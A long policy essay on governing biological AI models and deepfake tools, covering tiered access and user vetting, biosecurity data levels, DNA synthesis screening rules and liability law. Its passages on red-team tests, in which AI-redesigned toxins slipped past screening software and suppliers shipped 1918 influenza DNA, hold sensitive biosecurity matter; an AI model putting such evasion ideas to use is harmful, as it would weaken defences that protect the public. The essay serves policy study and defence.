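The checks are cumulative. If access requires only that users be identifiable and legitimate, they need a working email address or phone number and must belong to an institution or group with a plausible interest in the tool. If access also requires a reason, they must confirm their identity, for example by a video call or an official document, and show some connection to science, such as publications or conference talks. If access requires a specific project, they must also provide evidence of it, such as a grant, and the host may contact a colleague who knows the plans. Even the strictest of these checks is lighter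 than what DNA suppliers often require for orders that resemble a dangerous pathogen.

### Two tools under the framework

Suppose a university group has built a model that predicts whether a drug-like molecule will bind to a given protein, using published sequences and structures. The nearest misuse scenario is the design of a new toxin. But the model only scores pairs that the user supplies and contains no new laboratory data, so it adds little to what a poisoner could already do. It may work for proteins from many organisms, which is one of the three factors, but a wide range matters little when the ability is harmless. The tool belongs at level 1, so the group can post the code, data and weights online under an ordinary open-source licence without requiring users to register.

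Suppose another group has trained a model on the genomes of high-risk viruses and confirmed its predictions by measuring how different variants behave in the laboratory. This is a level 4 tool because the model could show which changes would make a virus more harmful, and the group's measurements exist nowhere else.

A vaccine researcher in Nairobi who wants to download a restricted biological design model would give an institutional email address, join a video call, list earlier publications and provide a copy of the project's grant. The host would phone a colleague at the institute, and the researcher would then sign a licence that forbids passing the model on. If the researcher needed only predictions, the host could offer them through an API without asking for the project documents. It would log the queries and could ask questions if a project on one virus suddenly produced thousands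 of requests about another.

Vetting works less well when a tool's level changes after release. When its developers published Evo 2 in February 2025, it closely matched NTI's example of a level 2 tool, a general model with no experimental validation. The bacteriophage experiments followed later that year, and laboratory success can raise a tool's level. By then, anyone could already have downloaded the weights. A developer setting a level, like an agency granting a licence, would therefore have to allow for what others might soon do with the model.

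### Who hosts the model, and who pays

Carter and Butchello leave the choice of host open. A developer could run the checks itself, though that is a lot of work for a small lab. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people a year apply to use a tool. Checking each applicant's email and affiliation for five minutes would take about 83 hours. Spending two hours on each applicant's identity, publications and project plans would take 2,000 hours, which is a full-time job.

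They therefore favour shared platforms that would host many tools and vet each user by the same rules. Funders could run a platform for the groups they support. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, has already committed to one. Journals might host the tools they publish. Several companies already sell access to biological models through a website, though for commercial reasons.

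Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow the access rules, and to pay for new platforms where none exist. The costs include servers, software maintenance, staff and lawyers to write the licences. Governments could also provide money, but some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by an American national laboratory.

Vetting can also fail. NTI notes that reports of unauthorised access appeared within days of Anthropic restricting its Mythos model to selected cybersecurity partners. A university server would probably be easier to get into than Anthropic's. But an intruder who can only send queries gets much less than one who steals the weights, which is a good reason to prefer API access for the riskiest tools.

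### Controlling the data instead of the model

A model can't easily learn what its training data don't contain. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep depending on large datasets, because scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to program them directly. Good datasets are also scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of that report. Computing power and code are now easy to get, while measurements of dangerous viruses require expensive laboratories and skilled people. A government could therefore monitor the few places that produce these data instead of the many that train models.

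*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed this in *Science* in February. A longer technical version, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Control on access |
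|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump to people, persist in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
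| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or drugs | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening of users in advance, inside a secure research environment with closer monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data, and the data never leave. Staff check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study patients' health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained there would also stay in the environment, because a trained model retains much of what was in its data.

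The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. They would stop applying to any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing saves lives. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write precise definitions. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review each decision by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind companies as well as government grantees.

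Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the paper itself, they backed a broader call, around the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, to keep AI from being used to do harm.

The scheme assumes that a model needs laboratory measurements linking a virus's genes to its behaviour before it can become dangerous, though its authors admit this may be wrong. Some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. Public databases already hold many sequences, so if these turn out to be enough to make a model dangerous, rules on new data will come too late. The levels would also be of little use if other countries with strong laboratories declined to adopt them.

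### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers have voluntarily left risky data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including people, and the model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. ESM3's developers saw a similar effect when they removed viral proteins. This safeguard is attractive to small labs because it costs almost nothing and requires no vetting staff, but it also makes the model less useful to vaccine designers. Later fine-tuning can restore some of the missing ability, so leaving data out works best together with limits on who can obtain the weights.

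### What scientists object to

Biologists have spent decades building a culture of open data and software, and many dislike having to ask permission to use a model. They argue that other scientists can't reproduce a result or find its errors without the code, data and weights. Most journals and many funders require authors to publish all three, so a lab that restricts its tool may struggle to publish its papers. Outsiders can also examine what a model can do if it is open. NTI points out that when companies keep their best models private, regulators and researchers know less about them.

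Carter and Butchello argue that a host should accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access. Journals have shown some flexibility, as when *Science* published a study of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders even though Microsoft, whose researchers worked on it, released the riskier data and tools only to vetted applicants. Under NTI's framework, most tools would fall into the lower levels and remain open or nearly so. Biologists already accept similar rules at GISAID, the main database for influenza genomes, where users provide an institutional email address and agree to the terms.

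A more serious problem is that vetting can exclude poorer labs. A host that looks for publications, a well-known institution and a large grant will tend to approve people who are already successful. The early partners for GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI released through a vetting programme in April 2026, included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. A scientist at a new institute in a low-income country might have a better project and still be rejected. Some researchers may also hesitate to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that a record of researchers' interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

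In reply, Carter and Butchello propose flexible criteria, having a person rather than software judge unusual cases, and free or cheap access for everyone who qualifies. Their best argument is that open weights aren't equally accessible to everyone either. A lab without powerful processors can't run the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2, even if it can download the file, but it could send queries to a hosted copy through a web page. This argument holds only if someone pays for the hosted copy. Otherwise, vetting would add a barrier for poor labs and give them nothing in return.

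Hosting also has to continue after the research project ends. A doctoral student who builds a tool usually leaves within a few years, about when the grant runs out. Weights on a public site need no further attention, while a vetted service needs staff, security updates and a budget for as long as anyone uses it. Shared platforms would help, but they mostly don't exist yet outside a few communities with a common funder. Secure research environments with enough computing power to train AI models have the same problem, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building one and user fees to support it afterwards.

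Academic careers reward openness as well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, explains that it took years to persuade these committees to credit open-source software. Most still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. A young scientist who follows NTI's advice could therefore get less credit than a colleague who posts the weights, despite doing more work.

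Carter and Butchello only partly answer this, by recommending that funders and governments create incentives over time. Their platforms might help, because a host knows how many people use a tool and for what purpose, which would be better evidence of a scientist's influence than a count of anonymous downloads. Funders could also make a suitable release plan a condition of the grant, so that every applicant in the field faced the same rule and nobody lost out by being careful.

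### Where vetting is worth the cost

These objections are much weaker for the few riskiest tools than for biological AI in general. Few people need a model trained on new measurements of dangerous viruses, and most of them already work under laboratory rules far stricter than vetting that requires a video call and a copy of a grant. Compulsory vetting at levels 3 and 4 is therefore reasonable, even though the danger is still only predicted. The case is weaker at level 2, where the checks would burden many more people and the tools add less risk. Developers should probably ask for no more than a simple registration for downloads at that level.

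New laboratory data on pathogens can raise a tool's risk level under NTI's framework, and the Biosecurity Data Levels would protect the same data. As with a review before training, hosting and vetting are easiest to arrange while the lab is still planning its experiments. In August 2026 RAND recommended protecting both biological tools and datasets as part of a wider plan against AI-enabled attacks, as Owens reported.

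## Does screening DNA orders make controls on models unnecessary?

To use a design from a biological AI tool, someone must first make it as physical DNA or RNA, which most laboratories order from commercial suppliers. Under synthesis screening, suppliers check the sequence ordered and the customer's identity. In Anderljung and Hazell's misuse chain, this check comes between the design and the harm. If screening worked well enough, governments would not need to control the models.

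### The case for checking orders

Screening covers designs from any source, while managed access covers only the tools whose developers restrict them. The supplier examines the order itself, so it doesn't need to know which program produced the design. Screening therefore covers designs from open-weight models already on people's computers, which can't be recalled through licensing. Most scientists would barely notice the check, since few orders resemble anything dangerous. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard synthesis as the key point for stopping misuse, even though AI now affects nearly every step in developing a biological weapon.

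There are also somewhat fewer suppliers than developers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers, while RAND Europe counted 1,131 biological AI tools. More importantly, a supplier has to make and ship every order, while a developer may publish a model's weights once and never deal with its users.

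### Two decades of voluntary checks

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes that experiment as the start of private efforts to prevent misuse. In 2006 the Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening procedure. The US government published its first screening guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

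Only 69 of the 700 or more known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the count gives a tiny firm the same weight as a market leader. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers.

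Even suppliers that promise to screen orders may do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues cite a red-team study, in which researchers attack a safeguard to test it. The team ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus in the name of an invented organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it. Membership of the IGSC made almost no difference, since 12 of the 13 members and 24 of the 25 non-members shipped the order. The virus's sequence has been public for years, so the suppliers' failure did not depend on AI.

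### Sequences that AI has redesigned

Screening software mostly compares an order with known dangerous sequences. An AI tool can propose a protein that may do the same job as a known toxin while looking less like it, which makes the comparison less reliable.

A team led by Microsoft researchers tested DNA screening programs in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). The team used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, and the programs that DNA suppliers relied on missed many of the new versions. After developers made changes, the updated programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the versions that the team thought most likely to work.

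The 97 per cent detection rate covers only the toxin variants that the team predicted were most likely to work, and the team did not make the toxins to check. Zakaria and colleagues add that, in later tests, some updated programs performed better than others. The study tested only the software, and suppliers still have to install the update and act on its warnings. Even so, the result is encouraging, because a handful of software developers closed most of the gap without anyone restricting a model.

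### What the new American policy requires

President Biden's administration made screening a condition of federal research money in 2024. Its framework would have started by screening sequences of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, and lowered the length to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the Biden framework within 90 days.

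The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, as a national policy known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Suppose that a university biologist with a federal life sciences grant wants to order a gene:

1. The university must buy from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The same rule applies to RNA and to any partner that receives part of the grant.
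2. The supplier must verify the customer.
3. If the order is 50 nucleotides or longer, the supplier must run it through a screener, a screening program or service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
4. Whoever operates the screener must report a flagged order to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must report any concern it can't resolve.
5. The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years.

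NIST will write the standards and keep a list of the sequences that screeners should flag because of their connection to harmful pathogens or toxins. The agency also plans red-team tests of suppliers and screeners. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves, and the influenza test suggests that their assurances were unreliable.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Grant recipients may buy them only from certified suppliers, and a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. NIST will set the conditions for limited offline use. Without this rule, a laboratory could avoid a supplier's checks by printing DNA on its own machine.

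The penalties apply to people who want federal money. The government can cut off a grant immediately and bar the recipient from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Officials will also tie compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The requirements phase in over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

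*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage, reports that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its wording vague and thought the 50-nucleotide minimum left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not old ones, which the government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange but doesn't require them to.

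### Buyers outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That share understates the problem, because the policy mostly covers scientists at institutions with biosafety staff and something to lose, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding.

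The policy would stop such a person only if suppliers extended the same checks to all their customers. A company that sells to both universities and private buyers may well do so to avoid running two systems. NTI observes that a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than companies that do. A future president could also revise the policy without congressional approval.

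### Two bills to cover every supplier

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of how the buyer is funded. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

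The bill would require checks on sequences and customers, with audits and red-team tests at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company. Suppliers would also send information on worrying orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy, because no supplier can see what its customers buy elsewhere.

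The rules would ease some of the burden on small laboratories and suppliers by exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks, letting suppliers speed up review for established institutions and offering technical help with ambiguous results. A supplier could also hire a screening company instead of building its own system. Mehta and Hopkins think a competitive market in these services would protect small firms, because fixed compliance costs otherwise favour large ones.

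A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. NTI also wants the law to apply to suppliers' foreign customers and NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

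A narrower bill has got further. In July the House passed H.R. 3029, which would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for NIST's work on screening standards, according to BillTrack50. This would help with the funding problem Endy raised, but Congress could authorise the money and still not provide it.

Companies that would have to comply with a screening law support one. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the backers of S. 3741. These companies already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay too. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies also stand to benefit, since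 good checks on DNA weaken the case for restricting models, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### Screening rules in other countries

| Place | Instrument | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | All suppliers to people in the country | In committee |
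| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, under rules that a regulator would write | Stalled in early 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Published |

The EU's proposal is the broadest of these. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The proposal would also require benchtop machines to have screening functions. New Zealand's bill would create offences for suppliers that don't comply, but it is part of a wider reform of gene technology and stalled in an argument over genetically modified organisms. Britain's guidance has much the same scope as the American policy, including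 benchtop machines, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

China has no national screening guidance despite its large market, although BGI and other big Chinese suppliers have joined the IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could influence such companies, since the United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. They estimate that American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. But a foreign supplier could screen only its American orders, so the effect on other orders depends on whether companies find it simpler to screen them all.

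Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would stop a given dangerous order. Because some suppliers would still fill it, they also want outsiders to be unable to tell which suppliers are the weak ones. A would-be attacker would then have to guess, at a high risk of being reported to the police.

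### Chemicals, voices and images

For toxic molecules like those MegaSyn proposed, the counterpart to screening is control of precursors, the ingredients used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists toxic chemicals and their precursors in three schedules. Member states must declare certain activities involving them and accept international inspections. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, coordinates export licences for precursors and equipment.

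Controls on chemical precursors work whatever software a chemist used, but a precursor order reveals less than a DNA order does. A DNA order specifies what the customer wants to make, whereas many precursors have ordinary industrial uses in large quantities. The closest match to a DNA supplier is a company that makes molecules to customers' specifications, because it sees the finished structure. Anderljung and Hazell would add screening at these companies.

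Lists also go out of date. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but the convention's members added them to the schedules only in 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in England. The convention does ban any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. But a sales clerk or customs officer still needs a list to work from, and a program that proposes unfamiliar compounds makes the list less useful.

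The identity of the buyer therefore matters as much as the product. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought ingredients through companies it controlled. Even if the convention had been in force, checking the names of chemicals wouldn't have exposed the cult's purpose.

Voice cloners and undressing tools have no comparable step. Their output is a file that can be used as soon as the software finishes. Phone carriers, banks and web hosts can intervene later, but they can't examine a fake before it is made, as a DNA supplier can examine a design before making the DNA. So even if order screening were a good reason to leave protein models alone, it would not be a reason to leave these tools alone.

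### How much screening changes the case for model controls

The earlier invented example of a biological tool shows how DNA screening interacts with controls on models. The tool had a benefit and an expected harm of $100 million each, and vetting its users halved the harm at a cost of $4 million. Suppose DNA suppliers block some share of the disasters before vetting has any effect.

| Disasters that screening stops (illustrative) | Expected harm left | Harm that vetting then prevents | Cost of vetting | Score |
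|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | $4 million | 12.5 |
| 90% | $10 million | $5 million | $4 million | 1.25 |
| 99% | $1 million | $500,000 | $4 million | 0.125 |

Good screening greatly weakens the case for vetting, and near-perfect screening removes it. Withdrawing the tool altogether becomes unreasonable at a much lower level of screening, since in the second row it would give up $100 million of benefit to avoid $10 million of harm. The decision therefore depends on how well suppliers screen. In one test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the order, which puts current screening much nearer the first row than the third. The American policy won't take full effect for almost a year.

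The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the two checks fail independently. Someone with convincing false credentials could pass both, and so could an insider like the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. A government with its own synthesis equipment can avoid commercial suppliers. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter organisms without ordering them from scratch. In these cases, a supplier's check does little, and limits on scarce data or the riskiest models may be the only obstacle at the design stage.

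Screeners also need help from the people who build models. The Microsoft-led team improved the screening software because it looked for the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes trial periods before release. These would give DNA suppliers time to find and fix similar weaknesses for each new protein-design model, and would burden developers much less than permanent vetting.

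Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, wants screening to be one layer of defence alongside measures such as managed access. The Belfer Center likewise treats biological data, biological AI tools and DNA orders as separate parts of prevention. How much effort each layer deserves depends on the tool. For a general protein model that adds little to what a skilled biologist can already do, money spent on better screening will probably prevent more harm than requiring people to register before downloading the model. For a model trained on new measurements of dangerous viruses, vetting users is worth keeping until red-team tests show that DNA suppliers refuse nearly all the orders they should.

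## Can victims and governments hold toolmakers liable?

Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can also prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Unlike licensing, it doesn't make a careful small developer fill in forms or wait for approval.

The person who misused the tool is the obvious defendant. A caller who clones a voice to get money has committed fraud, and a student who circulates a fake nude of a classmate may face prosecution and a claim for damages. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, not ElevenLabs, for the Biden robocall. But misusers are often hard to find, and many couldn't pay much, so victims and governments also try to hold the maker liable. Judges are more cautious about that, because the maker didn't commit the fraud and may never have heard of the victim.

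### Routes to the maker

In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. American courts have a rough test of reasonable care from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Requiring speakers to read a consent statement live costs a voice-cloning firm very little, so a firm that doesn't do this looks careless. Duty and causation are harder to prove. The firm will argue that it owed no duty to a stranger who never used its product, and that a criminal caused the loss. A court may reject the second argument if the crime was the kind a careful firm would have expected.

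Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for injuries it causes, often without proof of carelessness. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The company and Google agreed to settle that case in January 2026, before any verdict, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*. A voice cloner that copies a voice accurately is working as designed, so a victim would have to argue that the design was defective because it had no consent check.

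The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, but not money that someone was tricked into sending. A victim of an undressing tool may therefore have a claim that a victim of a phone scam lacks.

Consumer-protection law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and officials can usually enforce it without tracing a particular victim's loss to a particular product. San Francisco used it against sites that digitally undress people in photos. The FTC tried to make a rule from a related theory, that a company breaks the law by supplying others with the means to deceive. Some statutes also give people a right over copies of their own voice and likeness.

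### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. "Voice" includes a simulation, so the Act covers a cloned voice even if the clone contains none of the original recording.

People can sue anyone who uses their voice in advertising or fundraising without consent, and anyone who publishes it knowing that they hadn't authorised it. They can also sue the supplier of a tool if two conditions hold:

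- The tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness.
- The supplier knows that the individual hasn't authorised this.

*The ELVIS Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this a novel form of secondary liability because it applies to people other than the one who misused the voice.

A model that a fan has fine-tuned to sing like one star would almost certainly meet the first condition. Pocket TTS, which can copy any voice, probably would not, since it isn't meant to copy any particular person's voice. An undressing site is less clear, because it targets nobody until a user uploads a photo, and then only the person in it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "primary purpose or function".

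The act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting appearances. A film may portray a real person as long as it doesn't give the false impression of being an authentic recording. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract, which helps singers who may not be able to afford a lawsuit themselves.

### The NO FAKES bill

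Congress is considering a federal version. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas, meaning highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. The right would last for ten years after death, or up to 70 if the heirs kept using it publicly.

Under the bill, a tool would be unlawful if it is primarily designed to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation, if it has only limited commercial use apart from that, or if its supplier markets it for that purpose. A site that advertises "the voice of" a named singer would meet the third condition even if the underlying software could copy anyone.

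Suppliers of general tools would be well protected. The maker of a tool that passes every test would not be liable, directly or indirectly, for replicas its customers publish. The supplier of an unlawful tool would be liable only if it knew what the tool was or deliberately avoided finding out. A developer that isn't an online service could also escape liability by removing the tool as soon as it learned of the problem. For an open-weight model, taking down the download page would probably be enough.

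Accredited non-profit educational institutions would be exempt for non-commercial activities, as would their employees when acting as part of their jobs. A university lab that published a voice cloner for research would therefore face little risk of liability. The exemption would not cover a startup or a student who published one as a hobby.

The wording leaves a gap for the tools that cause the most trouble. Speechify's old slogan about cloning "anyone's voice in seconds" did not name anyone, so it would be hard to show that the company marketed copies of a specifically identified individual. The operator of an undressing site could make the same argument, although a court might decide that the uploaded photo identifies the person.

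The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republican committee members raised First Amendment concerns and a Democratic member noted the burden on platforms. *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, puts the maximum award against a platform at $25,000 per work if it follows the bill's removal procedures and $750,000 if it doesn't. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

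### What the maker must have known

Both measures depend on what the toolmaker knew, and a small firm that asks its customers no questions can often truthfully say it knew nothing. The FTC's 2022 proposal for a rule against impersonating governments and businesses would have made suppliers liable, but the rule it adopted in March 2024 did not. On the same day, the FTC published a new proposal with a lower standard, which would penalise anyone who provided goods or services with knowledge or "reason to know" that they would be used in an unlawful impersonation. A cloning firm that kept an account open after several fraud complaints would have had reason to know.

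Six technology groups and investors objected, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). The Consumer Technology Association questioned whether the proposal would force companies to police misuse of their products and discourage new products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported a ban on impersonating individuals but disputed the claim that supplier liability would cost companies nothing. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the record contained no case of a supplier passing on a false statement itself.

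The FTC had said earlier that supplying the means for deception was already illegal, so the proposed rule on supplier liability wouldn't change what companies could do. The rule would mainly have made it easier for the agency to seek penalties, which it can do when a company breaks a formal rule. In December 2024 the FTC announced that it would not go ahead with supplier liability "at this time" and limited its next hearing to the ban on impersonating individuals.

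Minnesota went much further than either approach. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 and victims can sue. Companies are strictly liable, whether or not they knew about the image or took precautions.

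| Measure | Which tools it covers | What the supplier must know | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Tools mainly for producing a particular person's voice or likeness | That the person hasn't authorised it | In force in Tennessee |
| NO FAKES bill | Tools designed, mainly useful or marketed for unauthorised copies of specific people | The same, or it has deliberately avoided knowing | Cleared a Senate committee in June |
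| FTC proposal | Any goods or services used for unlawful impersonation | It knows, or has reason to know | FTC dropped it in 2024 |
| Minnesota's law | Tools that let users create fake nudes of identifiable people | Nothing | Appeals court has paused enforcement |

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to block it. As the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) recounts, the judge found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, and that xAI would have sued much sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm. On 2 October the appeals court paused enforcement anyway while it considers the case, in a one-sentence order without reasons.

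In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, the legal scholar Kosseff (2026) expects that appeal to matter well beyond Minnesota because it may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. A 1959 Supreme Court decision is an awkward precedent for the state. The Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents. It reasoned that booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. Strict liability might similarly lead the maker of an image generator to refuse all requests for nudes. But the public would lose less, and a company can filter requests more easily than a bookseller can read every book.

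### Section 230

Even a strong claim can fail because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It has protected social networks from thousands of lawsuits over their users' posts. Whether it protects an AI company depends largely on who counts as the creator of the harmful material, the user who asked for it or the company whose model generated it.

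Two rulings by the same federal judge on 24 March 2026 suggest that a Section 230 defence depends on whether a company's software helped create the harmful content or only promoted it. Both cases concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the text and made some of the images, and the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's software had promoted advertisements that scammers had created, and the judge accepted the defence.

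Law professor Eric Goldman suggests in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that *Bouck* can be read to mean Section 230 does little to protect newly generated output. On that reading, an undressing site has no immunity, because the user supplies a photo and the site generates the body. The judge was also unimpressed by Meta's argument that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. If other courts agree, a firm can't prove it knew nothing by showing that its checks were automated.

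The investors in *Bouck* still lost in June, when the judge dismissed their case because federal law bars most state-law class actions over false statements that led people to buy securities. That bar is specific to investment fraud and would not affect someone suing over a fake nude. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a wider trend of courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least at the early stage when a defendant asks for dismissal.

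Web hosts and app stores that distribute someone else's undressing tool are in a stronger position than its maker because they created neither the tool nor the images. Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property law, which is one reason it matters that the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill describe a person's voice as property. Appeals courts disagree about whether this intellectual property exception covers state laws, so an ELVIS Act claim against a host might succeed in one part of the country and fail in another.

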